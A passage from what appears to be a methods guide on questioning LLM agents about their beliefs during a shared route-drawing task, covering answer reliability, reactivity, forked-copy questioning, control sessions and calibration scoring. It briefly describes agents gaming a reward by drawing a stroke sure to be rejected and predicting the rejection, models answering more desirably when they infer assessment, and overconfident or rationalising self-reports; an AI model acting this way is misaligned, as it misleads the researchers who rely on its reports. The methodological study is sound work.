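The saved context matters because asking again later in the session can measure a change of opinion rather than the stability of the original answer. If the follower changes its answer after five more messages, it may simply have learned something. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tests for such changes by asking a model for its opinion before and after a task.

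The Ask WhAI program stores each response and returns it whenever the same prompt comes up, unless the experimenter turns this off. Storing responses makes a simulation reproducible, but while it is on, repeating a prompt always returns the original answer and so can't test whether that answer is stable.

Rewording a question can change what the follower needs to know to answer it. A follower can answer "Which side of the wall is your line on?" without knowing where the route goes, but not "Is your line on the correct side of the wall?" Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, suggests using six to ten wordings and recommends having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before collecting any data.

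The list includes option order and framing because both have changed models' answers before. *Don't Ask* (2026) summarises studies in which survey answers depended on the order and labelling of the options, and in which models gave more socially desirable answers when they could infer that someone was assessing them.

### A worked example

Suppose the experimenter asks the follower for the probability, from 0 to 1, that its line passes the wall on the correct side. The answers vary for three reasons, and each has a variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

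- Situations differ. The follower is more confident at some of the 40 moments than at others. The variance is 0.010, a standard deviation of 0.10.
- Wordings differ, and by different amounts in different situations. The variance is 0.006, a standard deviation of about 0.08.
- Repeats of the same wording in the same situation differ by chance. The variance is 0.004, a standard deviation of about 0.06.

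The experimenter wants to measure the differences between situations, and the rest is error. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from situations. For a single answer, it is

0.010 / (0.010 + 0.006 + 0.004) = 0.50

So if the experimenter asked about all 40 moments once in each of two wordings, the two sets of answers should correlate at about 0.50.

Averaging reduces the error. With *w* wordings and *r* repeats of each, the wording variance shrinks by a factor of *w*, and the repeat variance by a factor of *w* × *r*, because there are that many answers in total. For three wordings with five repeats each, the reliability is

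0.010 / (0.010 + 0.006/3 + 0.004/15) ≈ 0.82

A single answer typically differs from the follower's long-run average for that situation by about 0.10, while the average of these 15 answers typically differs from it by about 0.05.

How the experimenter spends the 15 answers makes a large difference:

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Total answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
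| 1 | 15 | 15 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.94 |

Asking three wordings once each gives a more reliable measure than asking one wording 15 times. However often one wording is repeated, reliability cannot exceed 0.625, because the error due to that wording never averages out. In practice, the number of true paraphrases the experimenter can write limits the reliability.

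If an experimenter only repeated the question, the correlation between the two answers would be misleadingly high, because the same wording would affect both in the same way. The correlation would be (0.010 + 0.006) / 0.020 = 0.80. The experimenter might report this as the reliability of the follower's belief, but it applies only to the belief as measured with that wording.

The experimenter estimates the three variances from the answers. The spread of the five repeats within each situation and wording gives the repeat variance. To get the wording variance, the experimenter averages each set of five, removes the overall differences between situations and between wordings, and measures the spread that remains. In this example it would be about 0.0068. Subtracting the 0.0008 due to chance variation between repeats (0.004/5) leaves 0.006. The spread of the 40 situation averages, minus the error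 they still contain, gives the situation variance. Statistical software can do all of this in one step.

Some wordings may also raise every answer by the same amount. This doesn't matter if the experimenter only wants to know where the follower is more or less confident, but it does affect a claim such as "the follower is 80% sure". Kishore therefore calculates separate coefficients for the two purposes.

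The ratio also depends on which situations it includes. If the 40 moments all came from the easy opening of the task, the situation variance might be only 0.002, and the reliability of one answer would drop to 0.17 even though the follower was no more erratic than before. Averaging can also hide disagreement between wordings. If one wording gets answers near 0.2 and another near 0.9, their average is 0.55, a probability that the follower never stated.

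Kishore's tutorial shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In its simulated data, three models grade 120 requests written by language learners, using four wordings of the instructions and five repeats. Agreement between repeats looks excellent at about 0.93, but the reliability of one grade is only 0.74 when differences between wordings and models count as error. Asking the same model five times in the same words raises the reliability to 0.78, while using four grades from two wordings and two models raises it to 0.88.

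A researcher who needs essays graded may not care which model grades them, so disagreement between models is error. But a researcher who wants to know what a particular follower agent believes can't average in another model's answers, because that model may believe something else. If we count the model's own tendencies as part of what we're measuring, Kishore's variances give a reliability of about 0.84 for a single answer.

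### How stable the answers are in practice

Models differ greatly in how stable their answers are when a question is repeated. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted how 340 people had answered two survey questions, and each model made every prediction ten times. The reliability of a single prediction across repeats was 0.97 or 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. An experimenter who switched to a cheaper model might therefore need to collect several answers to each question, even if one was enough before.

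The stability of answers also varies with the subject of the question. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, asked a Gemini model each of 12 questions 30 times in fresh conversations. They reduced each answer to its main claim and measured how far the claims differed, as 1 minus their average cosine similarity. The differences averaged 0.11 for questions with a checkable answer, 0.19 for philosophical questions such as whether free will exists, and 0.34 for questions about the model's own experience. However, only before the last group did the model read a prompt telling it to focus on its own processing, so the prompt may account for some of the difference. The questions in that group were also about experience rather than the reasons for an action.

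Experimenters can make repeated answers agree by lowering the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next word. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that a temperature of 0 may be the least representative of how a model ordinarily behaves. If the follower draws its lines at a higher temperature, the experimenter should question it at that same temperature. Lowering the temperature also would not stop answers from differing when the question is worded differently.

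Larger models can give stable answers when the task is reframed. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a given condition, in 200 cases from each of four medical datasets, with five repeats. An alternative prompt told the model that its answer would be scored by squared error, which makes reporting its true probability the best strategy. Changing the prompt shifted the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the same prompt did, but it shifted Llama 4 Scout's answers substantially more.

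An answer that changes with the framing isn't always an error, though. Jhang gave models a piece of evidence either as "here is something else you learned" or as something that "someone said", and asked how likely a conclusion was. In 13 of the 15 configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hearsay moved the probability less, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. This is arguably sensible. A follower should probably also trust its own canvas more than the guide's guess about it, so an experimenter who rewords a question should keep the apparent source of the information the same.

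All these studies question a model about a text, a survey or a patient. None of them questions agents during a shared task, where the context is longer and a partner's latest message may dominate it. Their numbers therefore can't replace a check on an experimenter's own agents.

### Perfectly stable and uninformative

Suppose the follower answers every question about partner intent with "the guide is trying to help me reproduce the route accurately". It does so after every message, however the question is worded, and whether or not it has understood what the guide wants. An experimenter who counts matching answers would find 100% agreement. The answer is true, but the experimenter can't use it to tell whether the follower understands the guide.

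The variance calculation detects this case because an answer that never changes has no variance between situations, which makes the numerator zero. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that answers are too erratic or that they hardly vary. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a reliability coefficient for each model over 30 runs of a questionnaire, and explains that values near zero can mean the model answered almost identically each time. Stable but generic self-descriptions are a particular problem for questions about an agent's reasons.

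An answer that varies with the wrong thing, such as the length of a text, is harder to catch. Kishore made the simulated graders give higher marks to longer texts. Because length differs from text to text, the bias counted as a real difference between texts and raised the apparent reliability. The grades also agreed well with those of simulated human raters. The bias showed only when Kishore compared the gap between the two sets of grades with text length.

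The follower could have a similar bias if it answered according to how confident the guide's last message sounded. Its answers would differ between situations but stay the same when the question was repeated or reworded, and their reliability could be close to 1. To find the bias, the experimenter would have to vary how confident the message sounded without moving the line.

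## When to ask, and how to keep the question from changing behaviour

A question can change what the agent does next. Suppose the experimenter asks the follower which side of the wall its line is on. While working out the answer, the follower notices that the line is on the wrong side and erases its last stroke. Its answer is correct, but without the question it might have kept drawing. Researchers call this effect reactivity. It depends a lot on when the experimenter asks and whether the answer stays in the agent's context.

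### Before the action or after it

If the experimenter asks before an action, the answer can't be an after-the-fact justification of that action. But if the answer stays in the context, the agent reads it while choosing what to do, so it can become part of the reasoning the experimenter wanted to observe.

A question asked after an action can't affect that action, and it is the only way to ask for the reason behind it. But the action is now in the context, so the agent may give an explanation that makes it look sensible. For example, a follower that drew to the west by mistake might say that the guide wants the line to pass west of the wall, because that fits the stroke. If the answer stays in the context, it can also influence the next action.

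Delay is another problem, because if the experimenter waits until the guide has sent another message, the follower may answer with knowledge it didn't have when it drew. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Believed but Not Said*. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, each speaking once per round in random order, and the researchers privately asked for each agent's own answer between rounds. An agent that spoke early in a round heard several more messages before the next private question, so it could have changed its mind. The researchers therefore also looked separately at agents that spoke first and agents that spoke last. They used the private answer from before the round for the first speakers and the one from after it for the last speakers, so that nobody else had spoken between the message and the answer. Their results held in both cases.

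### When questions changed how people played

Economists have measured reactivity by asking some players what they expect others to do and comparing them with players who aren't asked. Croson (2000), in *Thinking like a game theorist*, did this with a public goods game, a social dilemma like DayTrader. Players who had to state how much they believed the others would contribute gave less than players who didn't, although the difference had largely disappeared by the end of the game.

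The effect is hard to predict. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, a comment on Croson's paper, report that they didn't find it in a similar experiment, and none of their explanations for the difference fully satisfied them. Across public goods experiments, researchers have found lower contributions, higher contributions and no change.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, tested whether the way of asking matters. Pairs of students played this game 36 times with the same partner:

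| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses up | Row player gets $3.80 | Column player gets $0.20 |
| Row player chooses down | Column player gets $0.20 | Row player gets $0.20 |

In 40 pairs, nobody answered any questions. In another 46 pairs, each player guessed the partner's choice before every round, with no reward for being right. In the last 46 pairs, each player stated a probability and earned up to 10 cents a round for accuracy.

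The paid question changed the row players' choices compared with asking no question. The simple guess made no significant difference, and neither question changed the column players' choices. Rutström and Wilcox also fitted a learning model to the row players' choices to estimate what they expected at the start. Those who got no questions played as if their partner had an 89% chance of choosing left in the first round, when only 40% of partners did. Those who were paid to state probabilities played as if the chance were 45%, and 35% of their partners chose left. The players who got no questions took about twenty rounds to catch up.

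Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the $3.80 draws row players towards "up", and that the paid question makes them stop and think about what their partner will do. Column players don't have that temptation, which could be why the questions didn't affect them. But the paid question also used a finer scale and needed more instructions than the simple guess, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

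This suggests that a short question may disturb an agent's task less than a detailed form. However, the explanation relies on human attention, so it may not apply to agents.

### Questions that reward the wrong choice

Payment can also change behaviour by giving people a reason to choose badly. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) give the example of someone who answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a right answer pays $1, and the stated probability *q* pays 2 × (1 − (*q* − *x*)²) dollars, where *x* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone whose best guess has a 40% chance of being right expects $0.40 for the answer and $1.52 for an honest probability, or $1.92 in total. The same person can get $2.00 for certain by picking an obviously wrong answer and stating a probability of zero.

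An agent that earns points for accurate answers has the same incentive. If the follower earns points for predicting whether its next stroke will be valid, it can draw a diagonal line, which the controller always rejects, and predict the rejection with complete confidence.

Pęski and Stewart work out which questions an experimenter can reward without this problem. Let *u*(*a*, *θ*) be the payoff from action *a* when the true state of the world is *θ*. In any decision problem, the experimenter can safely reward a question about the expected value of

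*u*(*a*, *θ*) + *d*(*θ*)

where *d* may depend on the state but not on the action. "How much do you expect to earn?" has this form, with *d* equal to zero. So does "how far below the best possible payoff do you expect to be?", with *d* equal to minus the best payoff available in that state. "How likely is it that you made the best choice?" generally doesn't, and in many decision problems no payment scheme can reward it without distorting the choice.

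The reward scheme must also give more when the expected payoff is higher, so that the same action is best for both the task and the question. The formula in the multiple-choice example fails because it gives a larger reward for certain failure than for a moderate chance of success.

An experimenter can avoid these distortions by not rewarding answers, but asking the question can still change behaviour. Pęski and Stewart suggest that the effect Rutström and Wilcox found may have come more from how people thought about the game than from incentives.

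### When the answer stays in the context

If a language model's answer is left in its context, the model reads it before every later action. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* defines a belief shift as a change in what a model says it believes, or in which action it chooses, after text has accumulated in its context. The definition includes text from ordinary reading and research, where nobody is trying to persuade the model. An agent's own answers also add text to its context without anyone trying to persuade it.

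Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, show how large the effect of such text could be. Their agents played Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to vote them out. A separate program estimated each player's role. Across 200 matched pairs of games, the werewolves' opponents won 39.0% of games when the agents' contexts included these estimates and 20.5% when they did not.

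These estimates came from a program rather than from the agents' answers, and it's unclear why they helped. Agents' actions seldom followed the estimates directly. The villagers also benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the villagers did. So belief statements in an agent's context may change the outcome of a game in ways that are hard to predict or correct for afterwards.

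### Forced predictions in household tasks

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to state a belief about their partner before every action. Two agents did 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. A language model controlled both agents, one playing a robot and the other a human. They knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and they couldn't send each other messages.

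The researchers switched three things on or off independently:

- **Partner's state.** While both agents are in the same room, each reads what the other is visibly doing, such as picking up an apple.
- **Object knowledge.** While both agents are in the same room, they pool what they know about where objects are.
- **Prediction.** Each time an agent chooses an action, it must first reason about its partner's next action and name it.

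This 2×2×2 design gives eight conditions. With four models in each, there are 16 comparisons between runs with and without prediction. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed successfully, first without prediction and then with it:

| Model | No partner information | Object knowledge | Partner's state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 54.3 → 56.2 | 58.8 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 57.2 |
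| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 → 72.9 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 77.5 → 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 → 76.0 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 81.1 → 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 → 75.2 | 82.2 → 75.6 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Averaged over all 16, the drop was 3.9 points. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the one increase, of 1.9 points, could be chance, and so could some of the smaller drops. The consistency of the drops is more convincing than their size. If prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because all the comparisons used the same tasks. But prediction also lowered success in four further comparisons, in which the two Llama models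 had complete knowledge of the house.

The agents mentioned their partner in 10–53% of planning steps without prediction and in 55–100% with it. The instructions required them to discuss the partner, so their reasoning alone doesn't show that they had become more attentive partners.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents committed too early to their predictions. An agent that expects its partner to fetch the cup leaves the cup alone, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches it. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, agents did less unnecessary rearranging when they had to predict. This fits the suggested explanation better than the idea that agents got in each other's way, but the researchers didn't test the explanation directly.

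The predictions were often wrong, and how often depends on the scoring. The agents finish their actions at different times, so when one makes a prediction, the other is usually partway through an action. The lenient score accepts either the partner's current action or its next one, while the strict score accepts only the next one. Suppose the partner is walking to a table to put down a cup. The lenient score accepts "go to the table" or "place the cup", but the strict score accepts only "place the cup".

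Accuracy on the type of action was on average 36.5% lower under strict scoring than under lenient scoring. The best accuracy in the main experiment was 55.8% under lenient scoring and 35.4% under strict. Seeing the partner's state raised the larger Llama model's accuracy by about 14 points under lenient scoring but only about 7 under strict. Roughly half the apparent improvement in anticipating the partner therefore came from recognising what the partner was already doing.

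The drop in success may not be due to prediction alone. The prompt that asked for a prediction also described the partner's tools, so the agents had extra information to read. They also had to fit the prediction, the reasoning about both agents and their own choice into the same limit of 250 tokens (pieces of words), which may have left less room for planning. A run that listed the partner's tools without asking for a prediction would help separate these effects.

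Each agent had to make predictions before acting, and those predictions stayed in its context. The result is therefore a reason to worry about answers that an agent reads before it acts, including answers about a previous action that stay in its context. It isn't evidence that questioning a separate copy changes the agent's behaviour.

Thinking about the partner can also help. In *Your Co-Workers Matter*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents, running on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, build block structures. Before acting, the agents worked through a prompt about their partner's goal, blocks and immediate plan, then reflected on their own mistakes. Together these steps raised task completion by 30 percentage points. Unlike the household agents, these agents could send messages, so they could ask about anything they were unsure of. They also got feedback from a program that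 checked the structure for errors. An experimenter who leaves answers in the context therefore can't assume that they will make performance look either better or worse.

### Questioning a copy

The way to avoid all this is to question a disposable copy of the agent, known as a forked copy. For the follower, the procedure is:

1. Pause the task and save everything the model would read on its next turn, including its instructions, observations, messages and any notes.
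2. Make a separate copy for each question, so that one answer can't influence another.
3. Add the question to the copy. Keep the model and temperature the same, and disable the copy's actions so that it can't draw on the real canvas.
4. Record the answer together with the turn number, the exact wording of the question and the follower's latest action.
5. Discard the copy.
6. Continue the original from the saved context, with nothing added.

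Huang and colleagues used separate calls in a similar way. Each agent read only the recent chat, and its private answers never entered the chat. Moore and colleagues similarly kept their doctors' private answers out of the medical record.

Questioning can still affect the task even when every question goes to a forked copy. If the follower's original instructions say that an experimenter will ask about its reasons, it may explain itself more carefully throughout the task. In a timed task such as Shape Factory, the agents could also lose time waiting for the copies to answer. An experimenter can avoid this delay by saving the contexts and asking the questions after the session. It is better to ask soon afterwards, because companies can change the model they provide under a given name.

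Even with a perfect fork, the copy has received a question that the acting agent never saw. A list of fixed options or a pointed question, such as "which side of the wall does your line end on?", can prompt the copy to work out something the original never considered. A request for a rating may even shift the copy's internal activations.

Rutström and Wilcox suggest a similar problem with people, who may have to estimate their own beliefs in order to state them, partly from how they are inclined to act. In their experiment, a model that inferred row players' beliefs from their partners' past choices predicted the row players' actions better than the probabilities the row players stated.

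An experimenter can reduce the problem by asking one copy an open question, such as "describe where your line is", and another copy the pointed one. If the first copy mentions the wall without prompting, the original is more likely to have been taking the wall into account too. But even an open question makes the copy produce a description that the original had no need to produce.

### Adding control sessions

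To find out whether questioning changes behaviour, the experimenter needs sessions without it. A good design has three arms, with sessions assigned at random:

| Arm | What the acting agent reads | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | The task only | Shows normal behaviour |
| Questions to copies | The task only | Collects answers and checks the fork for leaks |
| Answers stay in context | The task, the questions and its own answers | Measures reactivity |

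The first two arms should differ only by chance, because the acting agents read the same kind of material in both. If they differ by more, information from the fork is probably reaching the acting agents. The difference between the first and third arms is the combined effect of the questions and answers.

The unquestioned agents' prompts should contain no trace of the questioning. In the Werewolf experiment, the prompt without role estimates kept a structure designed for those estimates, which is one reason Gao and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference in win rates to the estimates' content. To separate the effect of content from that of length, an experimenter can add a fourth arm in which equally long but irrelevant questions and answers stay in the context.

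The third arm can also show whether earlier answers affect later ones. A follower that can read its earlier statement that "the guide wants me to go east" may simply repeat it. Its answers would then look more stable over time than those of fresh copies.

Detecting small effects takes many sessions. Suppose 80% of teams succeed when they aren't questioned, and leaving answers in the context lowers this to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 1,100 sessions in each arm. Detecting a drop to 60% would take only about 80 per arm. Running the arms on matched tasks can reduce these numbers, but an experiment with ten sessions per arm can't rule out reactivity of the size that Szlatincsán and colleagues found.

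### How often to ask, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues question every agent after every action. In DayTrader with nine agents, 30 rounds require 270 investment decisions, so asking three questions after each decision produces 810 answers.

Giving each question its own copy makes the model read the context 810 extra times. If the context averages 6,000 tokens, the decisions take 1.62 million tokens of reading and the questions add another 4.86 million, quadrupling the total. Putting all three questions to one copy cuts the extra reading to about 1.62 million tokens, but lets the first answer influence the others. Many providers also charge less when a model rereads text it has just processed, which should reduce the cost of copies because their context is identical to the original's up to the question.

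Checking reliability further multiplies the number of answers needed. Asking each question once in each of three wordings would require 2,430 answers, and asking each wording five times would require 12,150. Questions within the agent's own turn also add running time. In the household experiment, tasks generally took 9–60% longer with prediction, though extra logging and scoring accounted for some of the increase.

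Asking only at checkpoints requires far fewer answers. With questions after every fifth round, the nine DayTrader agents would give 162 answers, or 486 if each question were asked in three wordings. But checkpoints can miss important moments. The human pairs in *Humans' ALMANAC* averaged about 119 actions per session and marked fewer than five of them as misunderstandings or misalignment. An experimenter who asked after every tenth action would catch, on average, fewer than one such moment every two sessions.

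Saving a context takes far less compute than questioning it, so the experimenter can save every context, let the session finish, and then question forked copies from just before and after a mistake. The experimenter also needs to ask the same questions at randomly chosen moments when nothing went wrong. Without that comparison, finding that the follower was wrong about its partner just before most failures means little.

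## Scoring reports about the task and the partner

Answers about the task state are the easiest to score, because the program that runs the task keeps a log to check them against. Answers about the partner are harder, because the log records the partner's actions but not its goals.

### From free text to checkable claims

Suppose the experimenter asks the follower to describe the state of the task, and it answers: "I've followed the guide's directions to the stone wall. My line ends just east of it, which is the correct side, and there are plenty of steps left." Two people could easily disagree about whether this answer is right. They will agree more often if they first split it into separate claims:

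| Claim | What the log shows | Could the follower have known? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line reaches the wall | It does | Yes, from its own canvas | Correct |
| The line ends east of the wall | It ends west of the wall | Yes, from its own canvas | Wrong |
| East is the correct side | It is | No, the guide hasn't mentioned a side | Lucky guess |
| Plenty of steps are left | 12 of 120 are left | Yes, the program shows the number | Wrong, if "plenty" means at least 30 |

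"I've followed the guide's directions" is too vague to mark, so the experimenter leaves it out.

It's best to choose the facts to check before reading any answers. In *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an agent playing text adventure games writes its beliefs as short separate claims about its location, the connections between rooms, the objects it has seen, what it is carrying, and its progress, but it may not include plans. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly describes separate scores for an agent's position, whether it has a key, and whether a door is open. Separate scores are useful because an agent can be right about whether it has the key but wrong about where it is.

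With a fixed list, the experimenter can report both how many of the follower's claims were right and how many of the listed facts it mentioned. A follower that says only "my line has reached the wall" makes no mistakes but leaves out almost everything. Leaving out a fact doesn't show that the follower got it wrong, so the experimenter can ask another copy about that fact directly. The wording of a direct question can bias the answer towards "yes", however. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a method that asks a yes-or-no question about each variable in the environment, such as whether the key is in the box, and corrects each answer for the question's bias.

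Whoever sorts the answers shouldn't know which are correct. A marker who knows that the line is west of the wall may read "by the wall" as "west of the wall". Li, Weng and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Grounded in Imagination* by sorting a simulated robot's free-text beliefs into categories with fixed rules about wording, written without reference to the truth.

A language model can also do the sorting, provided people check a sample. For *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen and colleagues had three people label 180 actions by what each contributed to mutual understanding, such as acknowledging a message or repairing a mistake. The three agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.5 was then given eight of the labelled actions as examples, and it reached a kappa of 0.76 against the human labels on the other 172.

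### What the agent could not have known

The third column of the table matters because an agent can be wrong without having reasoned badly. If the guide hasn't mentioned a side, the follower can't work out which side is correct, however careful it is. But if the guide has said "go south, keeping the wall on your right", the follower can work out that its line should pass to the east, so an error counts against it.

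Information can also go out of date. In Li and colleagues' household tasks, the robot's description of the house lists an object where the robot last saw it, even if someone has since moved it. If the robot saw a mug on the table before someone moved it, a report that the mug is still there is false but reasonable. The experimenter can score the report twice, once against the current state of the house and once against the last state the robot observed.

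*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a stricter method, used in training. A program calculates how likely each possible answer is, given the evidence so far, and scores the agent's stated belief against those probabilities rather than against the hidden truth. An agent then gets no credit for a lucky guess and isn't penalized for being unsure when the evidence is inconclusive. But the task must be simple enough for a program to calculate the probabilities. In the Map Task, the program would have to interpret the guide's messages, which is much of what the experimenter is trying to test.

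### Calibration and the Brier score

A follower that gives probabilities is calibrated if about 95% of the claims it makes at 0.95 are true, about 60% of those at 0.60 are true, and so on.

The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. For a claim that is either true or false, it is

(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it's false. The experimenter averages this over all the claims. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

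Suppose the follower makes ten claims at 0.95 and five are true. Each true claim scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each false one scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The average is 0.4525. If the follower had admitted that it didn't know by saying 0.5 every time, its average would have been 0.25, which is better because lower scores are better.

The score also rewards honesty. If a claim has probability *p* of being true and the follower states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

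But calibration alone doesn't make reports useful. A follower that always says 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet the experimenter can't use its answers to decide which claims to believe. Another follower might say 0.8 for five claims, of which four are true, and 0.2 for another five, of which one is true. It is equally well calibrated but also separates likely claims from unlikely ones, and its Brier score is 0.16.

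For questions with several possible answers, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a version that adds up the squared errors for every option and runs from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly over *K* options scores 1 − 1/*K*, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.8 for five. A score of 0.4 is better than chance on this scale but worse than chance on the earlier one, so anyone comparing studies needs to know which version each used.

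The logarithmic score, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The ten claims at 0.95 average 1.52, compared with 0.69 for always saying 0.5. A single false claim at 1.0 would make the average infinite, so experimenters who use this score usually cap the probabilities.

### Calibration in practice

Li and colleagues compared their robot's beliefs with facts hidden in the simulator. The robot, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote its own questions, such as which storage spot was losing items, and gave each possible answer a probability. The table shows the results for six tasks, using the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The last column covers only top answers given a probability of at least 0.8 after the first relevant evidence appeared.

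| What the robot had to work out | Brier score | Score for an even spread | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for dividing food | 1.09 | 0.80 | 56.5% |
| Which meal to assemble | 0.37 | 0.86 | 23.5% |
| What an unseen helper will deliver | 1.22 | 0.91 | 65.9% |
| Which storage spot loses items | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0% |
| What a visitor intends | 0.91 | 0.75 | 65.2% |
| What triggers a change | 0.90 | 0.75 | 32.2% |

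In four of the six tasks, the robot would have scored better by treating every option as equally likely. The comparison is a little unfair, because that method starts with a complete list of options, while the robot had to think of its own. Before the robot had any relevant evidence, its list of options for the question about the unseen helper included the right answer only 26.1% of the time. The storage question had three possible answers, and none of the robot's 134 confident answers to it was wrong.

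The probabilities still carried some information. In the 56 episodes with beliefs reported both before and after the evidence, the average probability given to the true answer rose from 0.25 to 0.40. Li and colleagues conclude that the probabilities work better as a ranking of possible answers than as literal probabilities.

Converting words to probabilities can also distort scores. Singh and colleagues' agent labels each claim with a word such as "confirmed", "probable" or "doubtful", which they convert to a number. They report that the average Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode and describe it as below the chance level of 0.25 throughout, but both figures are above 0.25. They also convert "unknown" to a probability of 0, so an agent that says "unknown" about a true claim gets the worst possible score, as if it had been certain that the claim was false. Converting "unknown"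 to 0.5 would be fairer and might noticeably lower the early scores. A language model also decided which claims were true, so some of the measured error may come from its mistakes.

Agents are often overconfident about their own success, too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the differences weren't always significant. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 short coding tasks it would solve, but overconfidence seemed to be falling in successive Claude models. An experimenter therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that reports 0.95 confidence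 will succeed 95% of the time, or that a correction worked out for one model suits another.

Claims from the same session aren't independent. If the follower is wrong about the wall for ten turns in a row, scoring each turn separately counts one mistake ten times. The experimenter can average the scores within each session, then estimate the uncertainty from how much those averages differ between sessions.

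### Confidence and accuracy in CollabSim's Map Task

CollabSim's results for the Map Task look like overconfidence. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with restricted messages, the persona-based Llama 4 pair reported an average confidence of 0.99 but reproduced the route with an accuracy of 0.04. The persona-based GPT-5.5 pair whose guide could see the drawing was less confident, at 0.94, but far more accurate, at 0.98.

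There are 24 such pairs of figures, one for each combination of four models, two agent designs and three conditions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy across all 24 is about −0.57, calculated for this reference from the published averages. Taken at face value, it means that teams drew worse routes when they were more confident.

Most of this comes from differences between the models:

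| Model | Average confidence | Average route accuracy | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.973 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.925 | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.920 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.895 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Llama is the most confident model and the least accurate. Without its six results, the correlation is about 0.03. If we instead keep all four models but subtract each model's own averages, it is about 0.18. The correlations within single models use only six results each, so even the −0.70 could easily be due to chance. Claude's confidence was always either 0.89 or 0.90, which is too little variation for a meaningful correlation.

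So the table suggests that confidence barely tracks accuracy. It gives no good reason to think that a particular model's confidence rises when its routes get worse. An experimenter who used confidence to pick out the failing teams would do little better than chance within a model, and worse than chance when comparing Llama with the others.

These figures also can't show whether the agents are calibrated. The confidence scores are supposed to measure certainty about a shared understanding of the task, but a pair can understand each other well and still draw badly. Route accuracy is a score for a whole drawing rather than a claim that is true or false. To test calibration, the experimenter would have to ask the agents for the probability of a definite claim, such as "at least 80% of my line is on the guide's route".

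Llama's messages suggest that some of its confidence was misplaced. Chen and colleagues describe a Llama guide that told the follower to continue south to the area near the stone wall. The guide didn't check that the follower could identify the wall, and it didn't correct the instruction after the mismatch arose.

### What similarity between teammates misses

Inter-agent similarity, CollabSim's other measure, compares teammates' answers with each other instead of with the log, so it can be high when both are wrong. Suppose the experimenter asks the guide and the follower, at 100 moments, which side of the wall the line ends on. They are both right 60 times, both wrong 25 times, and disagree 15 times. They agree 85% of the time, but a team that relied on their agreement would be misled in 25 of those 85 cases.

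Stock phrasing can raise the scores too, and cosine similarity gives little weight to small words that change the meaning. "The line ends just west of the stone wall" and "the line ends just east of the stone wall" contradict each other, but they differ by only one word and will probably get similar vectors.

A baseline can show how much of the similarity is due to phrasing. The experimenter needs several runs with the same model, map and instructions, and then:

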